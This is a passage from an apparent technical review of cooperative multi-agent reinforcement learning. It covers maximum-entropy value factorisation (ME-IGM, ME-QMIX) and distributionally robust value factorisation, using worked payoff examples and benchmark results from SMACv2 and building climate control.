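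With a monotonic mixer, independent agents may be unable to match the ideal joint policy. The risky table of the two-step game has payoffs of 0, 1, 1 and 8 for (A,A), (A,B), (B,A) and (B,B), which a monotonic mixer can represent exactly. If the agents act independently, the probability of (A,A) times that of (B,B) must equal the probability of (A,B) times that of (B,A). Under the ideal policy, the first product is e^(6/α) times the second, because 0 + 8 exceeds 1 + 1 by 6. The best independent policies still rank the actions correctly here because the mixer is monotonic.

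When values are not monotonic, the ranking can go wrong as well. In the 8/−12 game with α = 8, the ideal joint policy plays (A,A) 36% of the time, more often than any other joint action. The independent policies closest to it in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which these methods minimise, play A only 20% of the time and B and C 40% each. Agents that then pick their most likely action earn 0.

In *ME-IGM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) observed nearly the same outcome with FOP, an existing maximum-entropy method. FOP learned all nine payoffs exactly, but its agents played A 21% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the lack of a constraint tying the agents' policies to their utilities.

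ME-IGM keeps the IGM condition between the utilities and Q_tot, and also requires each agent's policy to rank actions in the same order as its utility. A small network with non-negative weights, which may depend on the true state, turns each utility into a policy score. Training fits the sum of these scores to Q_tot by squared error. The agents sample actions from the resulting policies during training. During execution, each agent takes the action with the highest utility, which doesn't require the true state.

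Chen and colleagues' theorem allows Q_tot to fall by an amount that grows with the largest gap between Q_tot and the sum of scores, although they describe the method as guaranteeing steady improvement. The gap stays above zero when no sum can fit the values.

ME-QMIX, the version with QMIX's mixer, learned to play A with near certainty in the 8/−12 game, while QMIX chose B. It correctly estimated the value of (A,A) as 8 but put (B,B) at −28, because its agents had stopped sampling that cell. Alignment can explain ME-QMIX's advantage over FOP but not over QMIX, whose greedy actions also maximise its Q_tot, so the difference from QMIX must come from the data or the training.

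On 15 SMACv2 scenarios, ME-QMIX won 50% of battles on average, against 43% for QMIX, and ME-QPLEX won 47% against 34% for QPLEX. Chen and colleagues took the QMIX and QPLEX figures from an earlier paper. Their own runs on three scenarios with five units a side show a smaller gain over QMIX:

| Method | Protoss | Terran | Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 68% | 68% | 41% |
| Random policies from the raw utilities | 73% | 67% | 40% |
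| ME-QMIX | 74% | 70% | 48% |
| ME-QMIX without order preservation | 58% | 61% | 41% |

The standard deviations are three to five points. Performance drops most clearly when the policy scores reorder the actions. Policies built from the raw utilities keep the right order, so misranking cannot explain why they did worse than ME-QMIX.

### Preparing for a changed environment

A team may also act in an environment that differs from the one it trained in. Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, consider a set of possible environments and score each joint action by its lowest value across the set. Their robust IGM condition applies the subset version of IGM to this worst-case value, so every combination of the agents' greedy actions must maximise it.

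If each agent prepares for its own worst case, the condition can fail. In an example from the paper, two agents choose X or Y in one of two environments:

| Joint action | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| (X,X) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| (X,Y) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| (Y,X) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (Y,Y) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In each environment, the joint value is exactly the sum of the agents' utilities. Agent 1's utilities for X and Y are 0 and 0.3 in environment 1, and 0.2 and 0.1 in environment 2. Agent 2's are 0.7 and 0.4 in environment 1, and 0.5 and 0.6 in environment 2. Taking each agent's lowest utility for each action gives 0 and 0.1 for agent 1, and 0.5 and 0.4 for agent 2. The agents therefore choose (Y,X), which has a worst case of 0.6, although (X,X) or (Y,Y) would have secured 0.7. Agent 1's lowest utility for X comes from environment 1 and its lowest for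 Y from environment 2, but only one of these environments can be real.

Qu and colleagues propose that the agents share a worst case. Their theorem takes an environment that is worst for the team at the best robust joint action, and gives the agents utilities that meet the ordinary condition in that environment. This is not enough as stated, because (X,X) is a best robust joint action and is worth 0.7 in both environments, so environment 1 qualifies as its worst case, and the utilities for environment 1 lead the agents back to (Y,X). The remedy does work if the shared environment is worst for every joint action at once. Such an environment exists under the paper's assumption that conditions can vary separately for each joint history and joint action. In the example, it would give (X,Y) a value of 0.4 and (Y,X) a value of 0.6, and the agents could settle on (X,X) or (Y,Y).

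The practical algorithms do not depend on this theorem. They train VDN, QMIX or QTRAN on a worst-case target, and VDN and QMIX satisfy the condition for their learned Q_tot by construction. In one variant, the environment may do anything with probability ρ, and the worst outcome is a fail state worth zero. The target becomes r + γ(1 − ρ)Q_tot, with Q_tot taken at the next step, which is the ordinary target with a lower discount factor. With ρ = 0.1, a discount of γ = 0.9 falls to 0.81.

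Qu and colleagues tested the methods on controlling the heating and cooling of buildings, training in one climate and season and testing in others. When both changed, the best robust variants raised normalised return from 0.44 to 0.63 for VDN, from 0.48 to 0.52 for QMIX and from 0.65 to 0.73 for QTRAN. QMIX's gain is within the standard errors of about 0.05. An existing robust method, which trains on several environments, nearly matched the best robust variant for VDN, at 0.62, but for QMIX and QTRAN it did worse than ordinary training.

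In tests on a StarCraft map where three Stalkers face five Zealots, noise was added to the enemy positions that the agents observe. Win rates rose as ρ increased from zero and then fell, because at high ρ the team expects too much to go wrong and plays too cautiously.
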